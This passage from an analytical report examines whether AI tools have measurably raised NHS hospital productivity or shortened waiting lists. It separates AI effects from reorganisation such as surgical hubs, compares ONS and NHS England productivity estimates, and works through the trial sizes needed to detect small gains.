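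Productivity rose when a hub opened, dipped over the next two months while staff adjusted, and climbed from the third month. This resembles a very short version of the J-curve that economists describe for new technology. The gain also seemed to depend on the amount of reorganisation. Hospitals with two or more hubs had more than twice the average gain, while a single hub had no statistically significant effect.

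The pandemic complicates these results, because hubs began to open just as planned surgery collapsed. The productivity gain was almost the same when the researchers left out the first pandemic year, but one alternative method gave a gain that was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The study doesn't show whether the quality of care changed. The hubs also came with government money for buildings and equipment, so they too combined several changes. The number of operating theatres did not rise significantly, but the researchers consider those data too imprecise to rule out that extra capacity helped.

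The hubs' gain in output per doctor is larger than OrthoPilot's 9.7% gain in patients per bed, but the measures and the patients differ too much to subtract one gain from the other. Reorganisation alone can plausibly produce a gain of about 10%, so a hospital that redesigned its surgery, bought AI at the same time and then treated 10% more patients would have no grounds for crediting the AI. In the radioX trial of chest X-rays, reorganisation seemed to shorten the time to diagnosis without any AI.

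### Which comparisons are missing

Separating the AI from the reorganisation takes four groups, and each of the main studies compared only two of them.

| Study | Neither | AI only | Changed workflow only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Yes | | | Yes |
| Houston stroke trial | Yes | | | Yes |
| OrthoPilot | Yes | Yes | | |
| Hebei hospital | Yes | | | Yes |
| Surgical hubs | Yes | | Yes | |

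A trial that crossed the two changes would include all four combinations. Suppose hospitals test AI that reads chest X-rays and, separately, a pathway that gives patients a CT on the same day as a suspicious X-ray. The invented numbers below are average days from X-ray to diagnosis.

| | Usual pathway | Same-day CT |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 50 | 38 |
| **AI** | 48 | 30 |

The wait would fall by 20 days in hospitals that introduced both AI and same-day CT. As the table shows, AI alone saves 2 days and same-day CT alone saves 12. The remaining 6 days are saved only when a hospital has both (an interaction effect), perhaps because the AI flags more patients while they are still in the building. Adding AI therefore cuts the wait by 2 days in a hospital that keeps its usual pathway and by 8 days in one that already offers same-day CT.

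With other numbers, the same 20-day gain would lead to very different decisions.

| | Neither | AI only | Same-day CT only | Both | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50 | 49 | 31 | 30 | Change the pathway and perhaps skip the AI |
| Case B | 50 | 31 | 49 | 30 | Buy the AI and leave the pathway alone |
| Case C | 50 | 49 | 49 | 30 | Do both or neither |

A study that compares only "neither" with "both", as MASAI and the Houston trial did, would get the same result in all three cases. Economists mean case C when they say that AI brings benefits only after an organisation redesigns its work. In case C, a trial of the AI alone would find almost nothing, and a hospital might wrongly conclude that the software was useless. LungIMPACT found faster reports but no significant change in the time to diagnosis, which would fit case A or case C equally well.

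Such a trial would have to be large. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so chance affects its estimate more, and detecting one takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size. LungIMPACT was designed to detect a ten-day difference and included about 93,000 X-rays, so a trial that could detect a ten-day interaction might need more than 370,000. Measuring the time to CT could reduce that number, because far more patients have a CT than are diagnosed with lung cancer.

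It would also be hard to stop one group's care from affecting another's. LungIMPACT randomised days and radioX randomised half-days, so one hospital could in principle assign each session to one of the four arrangements. But every same-day CT uses a slot that another patient might have had. If patients in the usual pathway then waited longer, same-day CT would look better than it was. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid most of this problem, but the trial would need to recruit many more hospitals.

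Sometimes one of the four groups, such as the new workflow without AI, makes little sense. MASAI used the AI's score to choose which women got a single reading. Without AI, a programme would have to choose the women another way, such as by age or breast density, and might miss more cancers. When a reorganisation is safe only because of the AI, there is little point in separating their effects, and the useful comparison is between using both and using neither.

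Stroke care is probably the easiest place to start, because the AI alert and the team messaging app can be tested separately. Some centres could send the AI alert only to the radiologist. Others could use the messaging app without AI, with the radiologist posting a message as soon as she sees a blocked artery. A third group would have both, as in Houston, and a fourth neither. If the centres with messaging alone were as fast as those with both, hospitals could save the 11 minutes without AI.

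## Hospital-wide and national figures on productivity and waiting

Britain's official figures on health care productivity and waiting lists show no effect of AI. A very large gain across the whole system would show up in them, but a gain as small as the increase in visits that studies have measured for AI scribes would not, because revisions to the estimates are larger than that.

### How to measure a hospital's productivity

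Productivity is output divided by input, which can be measured as hours of work or total cost. If a hospital buys AI software that saves doctors time, output per hour may rise while output per pound does not, because the hospital must also pay for the software.

Output is harder to measure because hospitals provide many different services. NHS England counts each trust's appointments, operations, emergency visits and certain scans, and weights them by average cost. If an appointment counts as one unit and an operation costs ten times as much, a trust that provides 1,000 appointments and 100 operations produces 2,000 units. Either 100 more appointments or 10 more operations would raise its output by 5%.

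Some hospitals also treat more complex cases than others, a difference called case mix. NHS England therefore groups treatments by type and complexity and gives each group its own weight. It then compares growth in output with growth in spending after inflation. If output grows by 10% and spending by 5%, productivity grows by 1.10 / 1.05 − 1, or 4.8%.

NHS England doesn't adjust this productivity measure for quality, so a hip replacement counts the same however much it helps the patient. Some benefits of AI would therefore not show up in it, and others could make a hospital look less productive.

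| What AI might lead to | Likely effect on measured productivity |
|---|---|
| A doctor sees an extra patient in the same hours | Rises |
| A patient has an operation and goes home the same day instead of staying overnight | Rises, because the operation counts the same and costs less |
| A patient gets an X-ray report 13 hours sooner | None |
| A doctor drops a duplicate CT and the slot stays empty | Falls, because the hospital still pays for the scanner and staff |
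| Fuller notes move a patient into a more complex group | May rise without any extra care |

NHS England's method does count some avoided work as output, such as a referral made unnecessary by a specialist's advice to a GP.

Changes in how trusts record care can distort the figures too. Trusts have been moving their records of same-day emergency care from one national dataset to another, which can look like a change in activity. NHS England also warns of data problems when a trust installs a new patient record system, so a digital project can change a hospital's measured output even if its care stays the same.

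### Two British estimates that disagree

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that UK health care productivity grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 1.1% in 2025. Both rates are close to the average of 1.3% a year in the decade before the pandemic. Productivity in 2025 was still 5.3% below its 2019 level. In the year to June 2026 it grew by 0.7%.

NHS England's productivity estimates are much higher than the ONS's. *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (ONS, 2026) gives both for the year to March 2026. The table uses the ONS figures as revised in November.

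| Growth in the year to March 2026 | Output | Inputs | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England: NHS trusts in England | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| ONS: all publicly funded health care in the UK | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the gap between the two measures comes from differences in inputs. ONS includes GPs and dentists and takes most of its spending data from central government accounts, while NHS England covers only trusts and uses more recent internal data. ONS advises against comparing the two measures directly. The government wants NHS productivity to grow by 2% a year, and the consultancy Carnall Farrar (2026) tracks this target with NHS England's measure. The NHS beat the target by that measure but would have missed it by the ONS measure.

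The estimates also change after publication. In February 2026, ONS put growth in 2024 at 0.4%, then raised the figure to 1.1% in August and 1.5% in November. Its 95% confidence interval for 2025 runs from −3.6% to +5.7%, which indicates how far the estimate could move once full annual data arrive.

Healthcare Management's *'We're turning a corner', Streeting hails NHS productivity growth* describes an earlier dispute in which ONS reported a 1.5% fall in productivity for the second quarter of 2025 and the health department argued that NHS England's method was more reliable. ONS now estimates that productivity grew by 2.9% over the year to June 2025, though this is a different comparison from the quarterly figure.

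The ONS adjusts its annual figures for waiting times, survival and other outcomes, but the latest adjusted figures are for 2023, before AI scribes were common.

### Waiting lists in England and Wales

England's waiting list counts referrals for planned hospital care, so a patient waiting for two treatments appears twice. The list stood at 7.29 million at the end of 2025, according to NHS England's *NHS waiting list lowest in almost 3 years* (2026). NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, gives 7.11 million for March 2026. The list grew to 7.33 million in July, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS waiting list rises for third time in four months*, and to 7.37 million in August, according to Turner's *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* (2026). Lists often rise in summer, so part of this increase may be seasonal.

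About 65% of these waits are shorter than 18 weeks, and the government has promised to raise this to 92% by 2029. *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports a projection by the Health Foundation, a think tank, that 92% of patients will be treated within 35 weeks rather than 18. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes that the NHS's performance has stabilised but that it is unlikely to achieve any of the government's goals.

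The NHS waiting list in Wales grew for six months in a row, to 721,370 entries in September 2026, according to Nation.Cymru's *NHS waiting list rises for sixth month in a row* (2026). About 563,500 people were waiting.

The length of a waiting list is a poor measure of how much care hospitals provide. It grows when GPs refer more patients, as they have been doing in England. Gooroo's *Wait list falls but still not fast enough*, by a waiting-list analyst, points out that it shrinks when hospitals remove entries administratively, and that the NHS doesn't publish the number of removals. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026) lists two trusts that don't report at all, one of them the large teaching trust in Sheffield.

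One waiting list can also fall while another rises. In March 2026, the main list in England reached its lowest level in three years. English hospitals carried out 2.62 million diagnostic tests that month, 4% more than a year earlier, but the number of patients waiting for a test rose by 13% to 1.92 million, the highest on record.

### The claim of 25 stalled years in the US

In *Healthcare productivity has stalled for 25 years. Can AI fix it?*, Diaz (2026) presents AI as a promising remedy for long-stagnant productivity in American health care. The claim of stagnation comes from a trade magazine, not a statistical agency, and readers can't check it without knowing the measure and years it refers to.

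Whether a hospital's productivity has risen could depend on how it is measured. Suppose a hospital treats 100 heart-attack patients with a certain number of staff hours, and 80 survive. Twenty-five years later, it treats 100 similar patients with the same number of hours, and 90 survive. The number of patients treated per staff hour has not changed, but the number of survivors per staff hour has risen by 12.5%.

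Wong and colleagues cite an estimate that wider use of AI would save the US $200 billion to $360 billion a year, roughly 4% to 7% of the $4.9 trillion it spent on health care in 2023. Savings that large would show up in national accounts, but the effect of a single change would be much harder to see. Wong and colleagues also cite a study in which one fewer follow-up visit a year would save $1.9 billion nationally, about 0.04% of that spending.

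### How a gain in the clinic shrinks in the total

At the five US centres in Rotenstein and colleagues' study, 21% of clinicians adopted a scribe and saw 1.7% more patients as a result. If nobody else's visits changed, total visits rose by 0.21 × 1.7%, or about 0.36%. A centre with 100,000 visits a year would gain about 360.

Given the uncertainty in the study's estimate, the total gain could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.6%. The centres introduced scribes over about two years, so the gain in any one year would be roughly half as large. Outpatient visits are also only part of a hospital's output. If they made up a quarter of it by cost, the 0.36% gain would be 0.09% across the whole hospital.

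English hospitals delivered 18.4 million treatments in 2025, up from 18 million in 2024. A gain of 0.36% would be about 65,000 treatments, which is less than the increase of 91,775 between December 2024 and December 2025 alone. It is also less than the effect of one extra working day in a year of 250, which raises planned activity by 0.4% and is why NHS England adjusts for working days.

The total depends equally on how many clinicians adopt a tool and how much each of them gains.

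| Extra patients per adopter | 21% adopt | 50% adopt | All adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.36% | 0.85% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 10% | 20% |

A productivity gain of up to about 1% is no larger than the amount by which ONS revised its figure for 2024. A gain of 2% to 4% in a single year would stand out against the usual 1.3%, but a later revision could erase it. A gain of 5% or more would be easy to see, but it would require every clinician to see 5% more patients, or half of them to see 10% more. Giving every clinician a scribe would not achieve this if the effect were the same as that measured at the five centres.

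Even if output jumped, the figures would not show whether AI tools were the cause, because a new contract, the end of a strike or a milder winter could also raise it.

### Comparing hospitals with and without AI

Researchers could avoid some of this dilution by comparing hospitals. But Wong and colleagues write that results from operational AI, such as software for staffing and scheduling, are rarely reported and that organised trials are lacking. They mention early research suggesting that AI can shorten hospital stays, but give no figures.

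Neither the English stroke study nor the OrthoPilot trial isolates the effect of AI on a whole hospital's productivity. The stroke study measured treatment rates and transfer times, but not staffing or cost. The OrthoPilot trial measured length of stay and patients per bed, but in a single hospital.

Hospitals that adopt AI may also have been different to begin with. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, cite research on firms in general, across several countries, in which AI adoption was concentrated in large firms that were already productive. US hospitals in larger groups were more than twice as likely as independent ones to have predictive AI, which shows that adopters have more resources but not that they are better run.

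Suppose patients stay 4.5 days on average at hospitals that are about to buy AI and 5 days elsewhere. Every hospital then shortens its stays by 0.2 days for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison of the two groups afterwards would show stays half a day shorter at the hospitals with AI, even though the AI had no effect. A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how much each group changed, would avoid this mistake unless the hospitals that bought AI were better run and were also improving faster than the others.

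Hospitals' results also vary a great deal from year to year. HTN's *NHS trust productivity data published by NHS England* lists acute trusts whose productivity rose by as much as 14.3% in a year, and a mental health trust whose productivity rose by 46.4%. University College London Hospitals, which led the LungIMPACT trial, recorded a rise of 10.9%. The trial's faster X-ray reports can't explain that rise, because NHS England's measure doesn't include reporting speed.

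With this much variation, a study would need many hospitals to detect a small effect. If yearly growth differed between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a study would need about 135 hospitals with the tool and 135 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.7-point effect. Detecting a 0.36-point effect would take about 3,000 in each group. The study of surgical hubs had 101 hospitals, which was enough to detect an estimated gain of 14.5%. For a tool with a small effect, comparing clinicians or clinics that use it with those that don't makes more sense than comparing whole hospitals.

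### What flat figures can rule out

The ONS estimates that health care output grew by 2.8% in 2025, with an interval from 1.2% to 4.4%. If AI had let every clinician in Britain treat 10% more patients that year, output should have grown by around 10%. Either no such gain happened or something else reduced output enough to cancel most of it, and a reduction that large would have been obvious.

The figures are not evidence against small gains. Even if AI scribes achieved the same results in every clinic that adopted them as they did at the five US centres, national productivity figures would look the same as they do now. The figures also can't settle the argument about the productivity J-curve, because it predicts weak figures at first.

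AI may also have kept output or waits from getting worse, but a national total doesn't show what would have happened without it.

### Official credit for shorter lists

Governments may still credit AI when a waiting list falls, even if other changes could explain the fall. In January 2026, after a large fall in England's waiting list, NHS England (2026) attributed it to measures that included evening and weekend clinics, new diagnostic centres, surgical hubs, and sending patients "straight to test" without several clinic visits first. These measures add capacity or change the workflow, and none requires AI. NHS England did not separate their effects, so its account does not prove that they caused the fall.

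The health department partly credits AI for a million extra scans a year, but more scans would not necessarily shorten the waiting list, since some would lead to further referrals.

To show that AI had shortened the waiting list, officials would need to compare hospitals that introduced a particular tool with similar hospitals that had not, and count patients treated instead of patients waiting. Even 65,000 extra treatments a year would shorten the list by less than 1% if referrals stayed the same. England's list grew by about 260,000 between March and August 2026, so AI could have added that many treatments and the list would still have grown.
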